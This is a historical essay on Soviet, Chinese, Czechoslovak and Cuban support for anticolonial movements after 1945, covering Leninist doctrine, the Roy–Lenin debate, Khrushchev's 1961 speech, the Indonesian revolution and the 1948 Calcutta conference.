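# Soviet and communist support for anticolonial movements after 1945

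## What did colonized peoples lack in 1945, and who could supply it?

After the Second World War, communist governments helped peoples in Asia and Africa who wanted to end European colonial rule. The Soviet Union, its Eastern European allies, China and Cuba voted with them in the United Nations, educated their students, lent money to their new governments, and trained and armed some of their fighters. They helped because Lenin had taught that colonial revolts weakened capitalism, because the Soviet Union wanted allies against the United States, and, from the 1960s, because Moscow and Beijing were competing with each other. Most colonies became independent without a war involving communist weapons, and historians still disagree about how much communist help hastened independence in the others.

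### The colonial world in 1945

According to the United Nations, 750 million people, almost a third of humanity, lived under colonial powers in 1945. Britain ruled most of them. Its empire, including self-governing dominions such as Canada and Australia, covered a quarter of the world's land and had over 600 million inhabitants, only 50 million of them in the United Kingdom. British India alone had 389 million people in the 1941 census. France had the second-largest empire, with 103 million people, 45 million of them in France itself. The Netherlands claimed Indonesia, Belgium ruled the Congo, and Portugal held Angola, Mozambique, Portuguese Guinea and some smaller territories.

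Africa had hardly any independent states. The Map as History's *Colonial world dominance in 1939* shows British possessions from Cairo to Cape Town and around the Gulf of Guinea, and French territory across much of the north and west. Our World in Data's *A century ago, around half of today's independent countries were European colonies* counts 97 present-day countries worldwide that were under European rule in 1925.

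"Colonial" covers several legal arrangements here. Some territories were colonies in the strict sense, and in others a European power governed through a local monarch or under an international mandate. The UN Charter obliged the ruling states to develop self-government in their dependencies and to submit reports, but it set no date for independence. In 1946 eight member states gave the UN a list of 72 such territories. Portugal and Spain were not among the eight because neither had joined the UN yet. Portugal later claimed that it had no colonies, only overseas provinces, and this position became important once the other empires had gone.

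### What an independence movement lacked

A liberation movement is an organization that claims to represent a colonized people and seeks independence, often by armed struggle. These movements faced colonial governments that had police, informers, soldiers, courts and a treasury, and could call for reinforcements from Europe. They could usually find recruits, but they seldom had many modern weapons or a steady supply of ammunition, and few of their members had ever commanded troops. The movements also needed money for full-time organizers' living expenses and air fares for delegates speaking at conferences abroad.

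One movement's requests give a fair idea of what anticolonial movements lacked. In 1961 Amílcar Cabral, leader of the African Party for the Independence of Guinea and Cape Verde (PAIGC), travelled to Prague to ask for help against Portugal. *Code Name SEKRETÁŘ* (Telepneva, 2019) reconstructs the visit from Czechoslovak security files. Cabral and his deputy, Aristides Pereira, asked for weapons, money, experts to teach security work and instructors in "subversive activities". Czechoslovakia then supplied the PAIGC with arms, monthly payments and places on military courses.

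Czechoslovakia acted here as a patron, an outside power that gives a weaker party resources or protection against a stronger one, for reasons of its own. But it could not by itself get weapons to fighters in West Africa. The PAIGC also needed a host state, an independent country that let a liberation movement keep offices, camps or supply routes on its territory. The Republic of Guinea, a former French colony next to Portuguese Guinea (now Guinea-Bissau), filled this role. Cabral told his Czechoslovak contact that fighters could easily cross the border from there, and Pereira later recalled that Guinea's president, Sékou Touré, agreed to let the weapons in through the port of Conakry.

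Movements badly wanted diplomatic recognition, because a colonial power could treat a conflict with an unrecognized movement as a police matter inside its own borders. Several organizations often claimed to speak for the same colony, and recognition helped settle which one did. Telepneva (2021), in *Cold War Liberation*, finds that in the Portuguese territories by the late 1950s, the group best able to gather resources for an armed struggle stood to win the title of national liberation movement. Outside help could therefore decide a contest among nationalists as well as strengthen them all against the colonial state.

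Not every movement needed everything on the list. India's nationalists had a mass party and faced a British government that was no longer willing or able to hold the country. Independence then brought new shortages. An armed movement that had sought ammunition would want engineers and capital once it formed a government. The CIA's *The Break-up of the Colonial Empires and Its Implications for US Security* (1948) predicted that the new states would lack developed resources, technical skills and education, would be unable to withstand any major power militarily, and would stay tied to the economies of their former rulers.

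### The Cold War and the possible suppliers

The Cold War, the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union and their allies from the late 1940s until about 1990, gave colonized peoples a choice of patrons, though at first a limited one. The United States had the most to give. It had endorsed self-government in the Atlantic Charter, the statement of war aims it issued with Britain in 1941, and the CIA considered it the only country able in 1948 to finance development in poorer nations. But Britain, France and the Netherlands were also its most likely allies in a war with the Soviet Union. CIA analysts recognized that backing the colonial powers would push the new states towards Moscow, while opposing them would weaken the American side.

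The same analysts observed that the Soviet Union, as a "non-colonial power", could support the colonial cause without reserve, though Russia's own imperial past makes the label debatable. At the San Francisco conference that drafted the UN Charter in 1945, the Soviet delegation pressed for a clause demanding eventual independence for all colonies. Outside diplomacy, Soviet help consisted mainly of propaganda, agitators and the work of local communist parties. Stalin took little interest in the Third World, the Cold War name for the countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America outside the two main alliances, but his successor, Nikita Khrushchev, took great interest in it.

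"Soviet bloc" here means the Soviet Union and its communist allies in Eastern Europe. It does not include China, Cuba or communist Yugoslavia. Czechoslovakia had the most to offer in weapons among the Soviet Union's allies in the bloc, thanks to its advanced arms industry and prewar trading links. China became a possible patron after the communist victory there in 1949, and Cuba after its revolution in 1959. Once the Soviet and Chinese parties had split openly in the early 1960s, a movement that disappointed one could seek support from the other.

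*The Secret Struggle for the Global South* (Richterova and Telepneva, 2020) introduces a set of studies in which Moscow's East European allies started their own ventures, sometimes bold ones, although Soviet officials could and did rein them in. By the 1980s, several of these allies were selling military and security assistance for hard currency.

The International Department of the Soviet Communist Party's Central Committee managed relations with foreign communist parties and liberation movements. The GRU, the military intelligence service, helped deliver arms, train fighters and advise on strategy, while the KGB, the state security service, gathered information and kept up secret contacts. Telepneva argues that mid-level officials in these organizations shaped much of the policy towards Africa because the top leaders focused mostly on America, Europe and China. Until the later 1970s, the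 Soviet Union often had little military power south of the Sahara, and secret intelligence was a cheap substitute.

Non-communist states also supported anticolonial movements. Newly independent countries such as India and Egypt took colonial disputes to the UN, and in 1961 the CIA secretly paid the Union of Peoples of Angola, a rival of the movement that Moscow backed.

"Support" can mean anything from speeches to troops, and much of the confusion in arguments about Soviet influence comes from treating different kinds of support as the same.

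| Kind of support | What the recipient gained | What the patron risked |
|---|---|---|
| Votes and recognition | A hearing abroad and a stronger claim to speak for the colony | A quarrel with the colonial power |
| Scholarships | Doctors, engineers and administrators, after some years | The cost of teaching, and graduates with other loyalties |
| Credits | Goods or building works now, for payment later | Default |
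| Cash | Wages, offices and travel | Waste or theft, usually of modest sums |
| Military training | Officers, instructors and specialists | Exposure of the patron's role |
| Arms | The means to fight, and a continuing need for ammunition and spare parts | Loss or capture of the weapons, and a wider conflict |
| Troops | Direct defence against a stronger enemy | The patron's own dead, and possibly war with another power |

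Credits suited governments, which could sign contracts and promise repayment. Movements in exile had no taxes or exports to pledge, so their patrons mostly gave them cash, training and equipment. Some arms transfers were ordinary sales between states, such as Egypt's purchase from Czechoslovakia in 1955, which made Prague a regular stop for Third World leaders seeking money and guns. Foreign combat troops were the last form of support to arrive and were rarely sent. The main case is the Cuban force that went to Angola in 1975.

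### Two phases of decolonization

The first phase ran from the end of the war to the mid-1960s. Japan had beaten the European armies in Southeast Asia and broken their prestige, and the colonial powers came out of the war short of money and soldiers. The Philippines became independent in 1946, India and Pakistan in 1947, and Burma and Ceylon in 1948. The Dutch gave up most of Indonesia in 1949 after four years of fighting, and the French lost Indochina in 1954. Morocco, Tunisia and Sudan followed in 1956 and Ghana in 1957. In 1960, seventeen African countries became independent, and the UN General Assembly called for a speedy and unconditional end to colonialism. Algeria won independence in 1962 after almost eight years of war.

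Few people had expected decolonization to happen so fast. In 1948 the CIA thought further disintegration of the empires was inevitable, but expected low development in the Central African colonies to hold back nationalism there "for a long period". The Belgian Congo became independent twelve years later.

The second phase took place mostly in southern Africa, where the remaining rulers did not intend to leave. Portugal's dictator, António de Oliveira Salazar, refused to give up any colony. Portugal belonged to NATO, the Western military alliance, and Salazar used American access to an air base in the Azores, Portuguese islands in the Atlantic, to resist Western pressure. The white minority in Rhodesia declared independence from Britain in 1965 rather than accept majority rule. South Africa's white government ruled the country's black majority and neighbouring Namibia. Portugal, Rhodesia and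 South Africa helped one another.

Armed revolt against Portugal began in Angola in 1961, in Guinea-Bissau in 1963 and in Mozambique in 1964. According to Telepneva, the insurgents in all three got their military support mainly from socialist countries. The same became true of much of the fighting against Rhodesia and South Africa, and most of the communist arms that reached African liberation movements went to this second group of wars. The main exception in the first phase was in Asia, where China armed the Vietnamese communists against France. In April 1974 Portuguese officers, tired of the colonial wars, overthrew the dictatorship in Lisbon. Portugal recognized Guinea-Bissau's independence that year, and Mozambique and Angola became independent in 1975. Rhodesia became Zimbabwe in 1980, Namibia gained independence in 1990, and South Africa held its first all-race election in 1994.

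### What the archives can show

Historians know far more about this aid than they did in 1990, but their knowledge is uneven. The most useful Soviet papers, those of the Central Committee, are in the Russian State Archive of Contemporary History in Moscow. Archivists opened some files in the 1990s and closed them again in the early 2000s. Large new releases of Soviet documents followed in Moscow in 2014 and 2015, and the Wilson Center's *The Final Years of the USSR* describes further releases in December 2018, when this archive reopened after a move. When Telepneva began her research, she relied largely on Czech, Bulgarian, Polish and German collections. By the time she finished, she could read thousands of declassified pages, including papers from the International Department's Africa desk.

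Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 put most of this material out of reach for foreigners. Aaron Retish, a historian of Russia, says in Times Higher Education's *Locked out of archives, scholars forced to study Russia from afar* (2025) that most Western scholars now have almost no access to Russian archives. Russian citizens can still use many of them. SRAS's *Russian Archive Diaries*, the blog of a firm that sells research in these archives, reported in January 2026 that foreigners need special permission. It also said the contemporary history archive was still declassifying papers but withholding some files that its catalogue lists as open.

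The operational files of the KGB and GRU remain closed. The party's papers sometimes include analyses that the two services sent to the Central Committee, but not the records of agents, deliveries and missions. To study those operations, historians depend on interviews, the memoirs of retired officers and defectors, and the notes that Vasilii Mitrokhin, a KGB archivist, copied by hand and took to Britain. Historians can therefore establish what Soviet officials thought of a movement more easily than they can trace a shipment of arms to the front.

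The Czech Republic, by contrast, has released almost all the files of the former security service. Czechoslovakia features prominently in recent histories partly because of this access and partly because its foreign intelligence work did expand. The historian Jan Koura, in Radio Prague International's *Czechoslovak intelligence helped Cuban Revolution to survive*, says the foreign intelligence service grew from roughly 100 people in 1950 to almost 1,000 by 1961. Yet the Soviet Union and Cuba became more important donors to the PAIGC, and the Soviet role is harder to document.

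The open files are also slanted, because intelligence officers had good reason to exaggerate their influence over African leaders to headquarters. Cabral's contact in Conakry assured Prague that recruiting him would be a formality, but Telepneva reads the same correspondence as evidence that Cabral steered the relationship to benefit the PAIGC. It is hard to check the files against Cabral's side of the relationship, since his own papers in Lisbon contain few letters to or from his socialist sponsors. Participants' recollections do not always fill the gap. Pereira remembered meeting the Czechoslovak interior minister in 1961, but the files confirm only a meeting with the minister's deputy.

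The war in Guinea-Bissau is the best documented of Portugal's colonial wars partly because Telepneva could interview dozens of veterans there and in Cape Verde. She also interviewed people in Mozambique's capital, but had no similar opportunity in Angola, where the Soviet commitment became much larger. She studied the dealings between Soviet officials and the movements' leaders, so she left most of the ordinary fighters, and the rivals those leaders defeated, to other historians.

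## Why did communist doctrine favour anticolonial nationalists, and on what conditions?

The doctrine behind communist aid is easier to document than the arms deliveries because party leaders published it in theses, resolutions and speeches. Marx had expected industrial workers in rich countries to overthrow the owners of factories and land. But the colonies had few industrial workers, and lawyers, merchants and landowners' sons often led their nationalist movements. Marxists called such people the national bourgeoisie, the local propertied and educated class that may oppose foreign rule without wanting socialism. Lenin argued that communists should help them against the colonial powers while preparing to fight them later. His successors kept the principle but changed their minds several times about which nationalists deserved help.

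### Lenin's argument

Lenin's interest in the colonies began with economics. His 1917 pamphlet *Imperialism* argued that large firms in the rich countries had run short of profitable investments at home and were putting their capital into poorer countries, where labour and raw materials were cheap. The extra profits allowed employers to pay a minority of European workers well enough to keep them loyal. Lenin thought this helped to explain why so many socialists had supported their own governments in the First World War instead of overthrowing them. On this reasoning, if the colonies broke away, these profits would stop, employers would cut wages, and the workers would turn to revolution.

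Delegates took up the question in July 1920 at the Second Congress of the Communist International, or Comintern, the organization of communist parties that Lenin had founded the year before. According to the minutes, M. N. Roy, a young Bengali revolutionary, told them that European workers could not overthrow capitalism until it lost its colonial profits. Karl Radek, a leading Bolshevik, had a more practical reason for supporting colonial revolts. He calculated that under a workers' government, Britain could grow at most 30 per cent of its food and might face an American blockade. It would then depend on the goodwill of Irish, Indian and Egyptian peasants.

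The economic forecast proved wrong. Britain, France, Belgium and the Netherlands lost most of their colonies in the twenty years after 1945, but their economies grew quickly and none of them had anything like a revolution.

Lenin's political reasoning remains more convincing. He told the congress that about 1.25 billion of the world's 1.75 billion people belonged to oppressed nations. Soviet Russia was poor, and Britain and France had backed its enemies in the civil war. Colonized peoples were potential allies because they were numerous and had the same opponents.

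Lenin (1920), in *Draft Theses on National and Colonial Questions*, turned this reasoning into policy. World politics, he wrote, now revolved around the struggle against Soviet Russia, so communists had to bring all colonial liberation movements into the closest possible alliance with it. His eleventh thesis gave instructions for countries in which most people were peasants:

- Communists must assist "bourgeois-democratic" liberation movements, those that wanted national independence and political rights but not the end of private property. The duty fell first on workers in the country that ruled the colony.
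- They must support peasants against landowners, and oppose clergy and pan-Islamic movements that would strengthen khans, landlords and mullahs.
- They must not let nationalists pass themselves off as communists.
- They should enter a temporary alliance with the nationalists but never merge with them, and must keep the workers' movement independent even where it had barely begun.
- They must expose colonial powers that granted formal independence while keeping economic, financial and military control.

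Lenin made the duty to assist conditional and openly offered nationalists only a temporary alliance. He wrote that the Comintern should support a bourgeois-democratic movement only if it could meanwhile gather and train future communists, whose special task would be to fight the bourgeois movement in their own nation.

Lenin still wanted communists to be patient with national movements. When the Bolshevik economist Evgenii Preobrazhensky suggested that a socialist Europe would inevitably have to suppress national leaders who refused economic agreements, he objected that this went too far. In the twelfth thesis he wrote that colonized peoples had good reason to distrust Europeans, including European workers, and that communists should make concessions to national feeling.

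### Roy's objection

Lenin asked for criticism of his draft and invited Roy to write his own theses. Roy agreed that the colonies mattered, and if anything rated them higher than Lenin did, but he objected to middle-class nationalists as allies. He thought they wanted to replace the foreign rulers and exploit the workers themselves, and would side with the colonial power once the poor threatened their property.

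Lenin and Roy were arguing mainly about India, as the political scientist John Haithcox explains in The Daily Star's *The Roy-Lenin debate on colonial policy*, a reprint of a 1963 article. Lenin considered Gandhi a revolutionary because he led a mass movement. Roy thought a religious and cultural revivalist was bound to be socially reactionary, however radical his politics looked. Roy also counted five million industrial workers and 37 million landless peasants in India, and expected them to act soon without the middle classes. Lenin replied that it would take time to mobilize them, and India did not yet have a communist party.

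Lenin was right about the workers. In a note to *The Roy-Lenin Debate on Colonial Policy* (1963), Haithcox quotes Roy's later admission that Indian workers were few in number and that very few leaned towards communism. Roy had also expected the leaders of the bourgeoisie to settle for less than complete independence, but in India they gained it in full in 1947.

The congress nevertheless moved some way towards Roy's position. Its commission replaced "bourgeois-democratic" almost everywhere with "national-revolutionary" or "revolutionary". Lenin conceded that any nationalist movement in a peasant country had to be bourgeois-democratic, so the new terms distinguished movements by their behaviour rather than their class. Communists would support a nationalist movement only if it was really revolutionary and its leaders let communists organize the peasants. If the leaders refused, communists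 had to oppose them.

Several delegates still found the theses too generous. At the next session, according to the Communist International's minutes, the Persian delegate Sultan-Zade said support for bourgeois nationalists made sense only where their movement was very young. He warned that in countries with ten or more years' experience of such movements, the policy would drive the masses towards counter-revolution. The Italian socialist Giacinto Serrati said workers could use a middle-class uprising for their own revolution but should never support the bourgeoisie. The congress accepted the theses with three abstentions. The final text also required communists to discuss the form of any support with the local communist party, if there was one, a requirement to which Khrushchev later paid little attention.

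Neither Lenin nor Roy gave a rule for when to end the alliance. Haithcox infers three considerations from the debates: which class led the movement, how far it had progressed, and how strong the workers' own organizations had become. These required judgement, and the Comintern judged badly in China. It told Chinese communists to join the nationalist party, the Kuomintang, which was hard to reconcile with Lenin's ban on merging. In 1927 the Kuomintang's military leader, Chiang Kai-shek, turned on the communists and killed thousands of them. Roy was in China that year as the Comintern's representative, and his influence in Moscow never recovered. The Comintern turned against the national bourgeoisie in 1928 and moved back towards broad alliances in 1935.

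### From two camps to a "zone of peace"

Stalin's colleague Andrei Zhdanov restated the doctrine for the Cold War in September 1947, at the founding meeting of the Cominform. This smaller successor to the Comintern linked the Soviet and East European parties with those of France and Italy. In *New Aspects of World Conflict*, Zhdanov (1947) divided the world into an "imperialist and anti-democratic" camp under the United States and an "anti-imperialist and democratic" camp based on the Soviet Union. He described the colonies as the capitalist system's rear, in the military sense, and said revolts had endangered it.

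Zhdanov ranked countries by their closeness to Moscow. He put the communist-led states of Eastern Europe first, then Indonesia and Vietnam, which he called "associated" with the Soviet camp, and then India, Egypt and Syria, which he said merely sympathized with it. Vietnam's leader, Ho Chi Minh, was a communist and Indonesia's leaders were not, but both countries were at war with a European power, Vietnam with France and Indonesia with the Netherlands. India, by contrast, had become independent five weeks earlier by agreement with Britain. Zhdanov evidently gave more weight to whether a movement was fighting a colonial power than to its class or party, though he did not promise Indonesia or Vietnam weapons or money.

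His scheme also had no proper place for a country that wanted to join neither side. For several years Soviet commentators dismissed Jawaharlal Nehru, India's first prime minister, as a servant of the British.

Khrushchev gave neutral countries a place in Soviet doctrine in February 1956, in his report to the Soviet party's Twentieth Congress. He said that socialist and non-socialist states in Europe and Asia now formed a "zone of peace" with nearly 1.5 billion people. Newly independent countries no longer had to beg their former rulers for modern equipment, he said, because they could get it from socialist countries without military or political commitments. A government could now earn Soviet friendship by staying out of Western alliances.

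This change came with a new view of war. Khrushchev's policy of peaceful coexistence meant competing with the West by all means short of war between states. *The Twentieth Congress of the Communist Party of the Soviet Union* (1956), a report by the US State Department's Office of Intelligence Research, noted that Soviet leaders now described war as preventable and accepted that foreign communists might win power through parliaments. The department's analysts thought the aim was to make the Soviet Union look normal and tolerant, especially to underdeveloped countries, without conceding anything important to the West.

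The new view also made the colonies more important in communist theory. The First World War had opened the way to revolution in Russia, and the Second to communist rule in Eastern Europe and China. If nuclear weapons now made a third war too dangerous, communists needed another explanation of how capitalism would decline, and the loss of its colonies was part of that explanation.

### National democracy and the non-capitalist path

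Soviet friendship with governments such as Nehru's left open how their countries would become socialist. In November 1960, 81 communist parties met in Moscow, and the Soviet delegation proposed an intermediate stage called the "national democratic state". William Shinn's *The "National Democratic State"* (1963) describes this as a model of transitional government for less-developed societies. The conference's statement defined it as a state that defended its political and economic independence, refused military blocs and foreign bases, resisted foreign capital and rejected dictatorship. Its people would be free to form parties and unions and to press for land reform.

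Shinn contrasts this model with Mao's "new democracy" for colonial and semi-colonial countries, a joint dictatorship of several classes that in effect meant communist control. In the Soviet version, the national bourgeoisie would govern, which was a large concession. The Moscow statement described the national bourgeoisie as progressive because it opposed imperialism, but warned that it was unstable and increasingly likely to compromise with the West as conflict between rich and poor sharpened at home. Roy had made much the same complaint forty years earlier, though he drew a different conclusion.

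The model included a route to socialism, the "non-capitalist path". Lenin had outlined the idea in 1920, when he told the Comintern that poor countries could reach communism without passing through capitalism if workers in advanced countries helped them. He admitted that he could not say how. Soviet theorists now proposed state-owned industry, land reform, curbs on foreign companies, and trade with the socialist countries. Khrushchev cited the Soviet republics of Central Asia as proof that the path worked, although their peoples had not chosen Russian rule.

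Lenin had expected communists and peasants' councils to lead the transition to socialism. In the 1960s Soviet theorists accepted that army officers and nationalist presidents could begin it, so a government's policies came to matter more than who ran it. The Soviet Union could easily waive its political conditions. It continued to aid Egypt after President Gamal Abdel Nasser began imprisoning communists in large numbers in 1959.

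The theorists also struggled to fit their categories to real societies. In many colonies foreign companies owned the large enterprises, and the local "bourgeoisie" consisted mostly of traders and moneylenders. Officials in the International Department conceded that kinship, caste and religion often meant more to people than class. In 1961 a Soviet journal of Asian and African studies, cited by Shinn, still listed the problems of national democracy as a first-priority research task. By then East German leaders had named Cuba as an example of national democracy.

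### Khrushchev's speech of 6 January 1961

Khrushchev explained the results of the Moscow conference to an audience from the party's training and research institutes on 6 January 1961. The speech became the best-known Soviet statement on colonial wars. In it, he sorted wars into three kinds, each with its own policy (English edition, *For New Victories for the World Communist Movement*, 1963).

| Kind of war | His examples | His position |
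|---|---|---|
| World war | The two world wars; a future nuclear war | Oppose it; the socialist countries are now strong enough to prevent it |
| Local war | The British, French and Israeli attack on Egypt in 1956 | Oppose it, because it could grow into a nuclear war |
| War of liberation or popular uprising | Vietnam and Algeria against France; Cuba against the dictator Fulgencio Batista | Support it "wholeheartedly and without reservations" |

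In this doctrine, a war of national liberation was an armed uprising by a colonized people, and therefore just. Khrushchev said that such wars were inevitable as long as colonialism existed, because colonial powers did not give up territory voluntarily. He called the Algerian revolt a "sacred war" and said that the Soviet Union had helped, and would continue to help, peoples fighting for their freedom. He extended the category beyond colonies by including Cuba. Cuba had been independent since 1902, and Fidel Castro's rebels had overthrown a US-backed Cuban ruler.

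He sorted the wars by who was fighting and why, and not by how dangerous they were. This left a gap in his reasoning. He opposed local wars because they might spread, but a liberation war could spread too, as his own account of Vietnam made clear. The United States had stayed out of the French war there, he said, because American troops would have brought in China, the Soviet Union and other socialist countries, and the fighting could have become a world war. Fear of escalation had therefore protected the Vietnamese. (The history is doubtful. Washington paid for much of the French war effort, and in 1954 President Eisenhower held back partly because Britain would not join him and Congress would not act without allies.)

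Such protection works only if the patron seems willing to fight, and Khrushchev never said he was. He did not specify what help Algeria had received or would receive, and he repeated the Moscow conference's statement that communists opposed the "export of revolution". He also spent several pages on the effects of nuclear war, citing the chemist Linus Pauling's estimate that 500 to 750 million people could die within sixty days. A movement could tell from the speech that Moscow approved of its war, but not whether Moscow would take risks for it.

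Within weeks, CIA analysts wrote in their *Current Intelligence Weekly Review* that Khrushchev had evaded the question of whether aid to liberation forces would go as far as risking military clashes with the West. They expected the Soviets to become more active in colonial areas, but to take only limited risks for political gain. They also thought he was answering Chinese leaders, who accused him of timidity and wanted less aid for neutral politicians such as Nehru, Nasser and Indonesia's Sukarno. They judged that he was defending his courtship of these men, even at the expense of the communist parties in their countries.

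Others in Washington found the speech more alarming. John F. Kennedy, who became president two weeks after it, told senior officials to study it and soon ordered more training for fighting guerrillas. In June Stefan Possony, a Georgetown University professor, testified about the speech to a Senate subcommittee. His testimony appears in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Analysis of the Khrushchev Speech of January 6, 1961* (1961). Possony called the speech "Khrushchev's Mein Kampf", a public plan for conquest that Western readers were not taking seriously enough. He read the speech as setting a timetable in which Asia, Africa and Latin America would be the active fronts until the Soviet economy overtook the American one, between 1965 and 1970, and the decisive struggle would follow.

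The CIA's reading fits the text better. Khrushchev predicted that communism would win everywhere and promised to help rebels, but he argued at length that communists did not need a war between states to win, which makes Hitler a poor comparison. He was vague about the risks partly because a firm promise to fight for Algeria would have alarmed the West, while a refusal would have proved the Chinese right.

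### Ideology or state interest?

People have suspected since the doctrine began that it merely disguised Russian interests. In 1920 the Italian delegate Antonio Graziadei told the Communist International that no one could separate the organization from the Soviet government. He feared that necessity might push the Russian communists into opportunism against their will, and he proposed replacing the promise of "support" for nationalists with a looser "active interest".

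Later texts give the charge some weight. Lenin's tenth thesis had required a country that won its revolution to make the greatest national sacrifices to overthrow capitalism elsewhere. By 1961 Khrushchev was telling communists that they had a duty to safeguard peace so that the existing socialist countries could develop. He also said that aid had only one aim, to strengthen the new countries' independence, but acknowledged that it could affect their future development.

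Scholars who stress power argue that the Soviet Union supported colonial revolts because the colonies belonged to its opponents, and dropped local communists when they got in the way. Hans Morgenthau argued in *Politics Among Nations* (1948) that governments regularly present the pursuit of power in moral or ideological terms. Great powers had backed their rivals' rebels before. Germany helped Irish and Indian nationalists against Britain during the First World War, and sent Lenin home to Russia in 1917.

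Historians who stress ideology argue that Soviet leaders believed what they said. Odd Arne Westad, in *The Global Cold War* (2005), argues that Washington and Moscow each intervened in the Third World to prove that its own model of society would work everywhere. Vojtech Mastny, who studied newly opened communist archives for *The Cold War and Soviet Insecurity* (1996), was struck by how closely the private thinking of Soviet insiders matched their public language. This is strong evidence that their ideology was not merely a disguise, but it does not prove that belief caused the policy, since people can sincerely believe what suits them. Vladislav Zubok and Constantine Pleshakov, in *Inside the Kremlin's Cold War* (1996), take a middle position and describe Soviet leaders as pursuing revolution and imperial security together.

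Doctrine and interest are hard to separate as explanations, because that would take cases in which they clearly required different things. Lenin had approved alliances with non-communists and had never said when they must end, so a Soviet official could defend almost any partner from the texts. This applies even to Soviet aid to governments that jailed communists, where interest seems to have prevailed over doctrine. Because the doctrine allowed so much, it is also a poor guide to what Moscow would do next.

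Lenin had written that the colonized peoples' only salvation lay in the victory of Soviet power. Communists who accepted this saw no conflict between putting Soviet security first in every dispute and serving the colonies.

Doctrine best explains whom Soviet leaders regarded as possible friends and why they expected nationalists to move towards socialism with a little support. It explains much less about how much help they would give or how far they would go, because the texts set no amounts or limits. Fear of war with the United States made Soviet leaders more cautious, but competition with China pressed them to do more, since whenever Moscow neglected an armed movement, Beijing could cite this as proof that the Soviet party had given up on revolution.

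## What did Stalin and Mao do for the first anticolonial wars, 1945 to 1954?

Indonesia declared independence on 17 August 1945 and Vietnam on 2 September, as the Japanese occupation of both countries collapsed. The Dutch and the French tried to reclaim their colonies, and both new republics went to war. In 1947 Zhdanov described both countries as associated with the Soviet camp, yet Stalin sent neither of them weapons in the 1940s. Indonesia won independence in 1949, after its government had crushed a communist rising. The Vietnamese communists fought until 1954, with Chinese arms in the last four years, and gained control of half the country.

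### Indonesia: from hesitation to hostility

The Soviet press took months to settle on a view of Indonesia. *The Soviet View of the Indonesian Revolution* (McVey 1957) traces the change in *Pravda*, the party newspaper. Its first report on the islands after the declaration of independence covered the British occupation of Timor but did not mention the new republic. In late October it mentioned a government under "Dr. Soikarno" (President Sukarno), and in December it began to treat that government as the rightful one. The Dutch and Australian communist parties had come out for the republic weeks earlier.

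McVey suggests that Stalin had reasons to wait. The main colonial powers were his wartime allies, and he wanted them to accept his control of Eastern Europe. The French Communists also hoped to win power through elections, and a Soviet campaign against empire would have embarrassed them while France was trying to recover its colonies.

By 1946 Soviet theory allowed for a republic led by non-communists. Eugene Varga, the leading Soviet economist, argued that the war had loosened the colonies' financial dependence on Europe and strengthened the local workers and bourgeoisie, the two classes he expected to lead the fight for independence. Soviet help over the next two years was diplomatic. In January 1946 Ukraine, a Soviet republic with its own UN seat, complained to the Security Council that British troops were fighting Indonesians. After the Dutch attacked the Indonesian republic in July 1947,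 the Soviet delegate proposed that a commission of Council members supervise the ceasefire, but France vetoed the proposal.

Relations between the Soviet Union and the Indonesian republic worsened in 1948. In January Amir Sjarifuddin, the prime minister and secretly a communist, resigned in a dispute over concessions to the Dutch. Mohammad Hatta, an anticommunist, formed the next government. In May the republic's envoy in Prague, a communist named Suripno, revealed that Moscow had agreed to exchange consuls with Indonesia. Hatta wanted American goodwill and did not carry out the agreement. Suripno came home in August with Muso, a veteran party leader who had lived in the Soviet Union for many years.

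Muso merged the left-wing parties into a single communist party and demanded that it lead the revolution. On 18 September his followers seized Madiun, a town in East Java. *Communism in the Republic of Indonesia* (1948), an unsigned report written that month, described the communists as strong in the unions but too weak to rule by legitimate means. The communists may not have planned the rising, at least not for that date. George Kahin, who was in Indonesia at the time and later wrote *Nationalism and Revolution in Indonesia* (1952), thought local followers had acted too early. He believed Muso and Sjarifuddin, who were away on a speaking tour, then felt bound to join them.

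Sukarno told Indonesians by radio to choose between Muso and himself. The army retook Madiun in less than two weeks, killed Muso in October and shot Sjarifuddin in December. Thousands of people died in the fighting and in reprisals by both sides.

Soviet commentators now treated Sukarno and Hatta as servants of American imperialism. In December 1949, two weeks before the Dutch handed over sovereignty, the Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution welcoming the settlement. It recognized independent Indonesia the following month, but the two countries did not exchange embassies until 1954, according to the Wilson Center's *Soviet Policy in Indonesia during the "Liberal Democracy" Period, 1950-1959*.

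### What Madiun changed in Washington

The failed rising improved the republic's standing in the United States. American officials had leaned towards the Netherlands, a European ally they were rebuilding with Marshall Plan money, and they worried that an independent Indonesia might turn communist. The republic had now put down a communist revolt without outside troops, while communists were winning the civil war in China. Robert McMahon's *Colonialism and Cold War* (1981) treats this as a major reason American policy moved towards supporting independence.

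Although the republic had put down the communist revolt at Madiun, the Dutch attacked it again on 19 December 1948 and captured its capital, along with Sukarno and Hatta. Arresting the men who had defeated the communists made it hard for the Dutch to present the attack as a defence against communism. The United States suspended the Marshall aid meant for the Dutch administration in Indonesia, and some senators wanted to end aid to the Netherlands itself. In the spring of 1949 Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, warned the Dutch that they could lose American military aid. The Dutch army was also failing to suppress the guerrillas. The Dutch agreed to negotiate, and at the end of the year they gave up all of the colony except western New Guinea.

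Historians cannot separate Madiun's effect on American policy from that of the Dutch attack, which came only three months later and caused an outcry in Asia and in Congress. A reasonable reading is that Madiun led American officials to think they could safely press the Dutch, and that the attack then convinced them they had to do so urgently.

### Did the Calcutta conference carry orders for revolt?

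Madiun was one of several communist revolts that year. Fighting had begun in Burma in March and in Malaya in June, and communists were also rebelling in India and the Philippines. Many Western observers concluded that Moscow had ordered the revolts and that Soviet agents had passed on the instructions in February at a conference of Southeast Asian youth and students in Calcutta. Two communist-controlled international youth organizations had sponsored the conference, and its speakers talked a good deal about violence.

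*The Calcutta Conference and the Southeast Asian Uprisings* (McVey 1958) traces the conference to young delegates at another meeting in New Delhi. They proposed it in the spring of 1947, before Zhdanov announced that the world was divided into two camps. They planned to hold it that November in Indonesia, and the Indonesian hosts chose Madiun, later the site of a communist uprising. The organizers moved it to Calcutta only because the Dutch attacked. McVey also noted that people had attributed the same "orders" to several other sources, including a supposed meeting in Harbin and the Soviet legation in Bangkok. Someone may still have used the conference to pass on instructions, but its history shows that Moscow did not invent it for that purpose.

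Soviet party archives have since made the story much less likely. Efimova (2009), in *Did the Soviet Union instruct Southeast Asian communists to revolt?*, read the Central Committee's secret working papers on the conference and found no plan to call for uprisings. Soviet officials wanted more information and closer links, and were cautious about the local parties' prospects.

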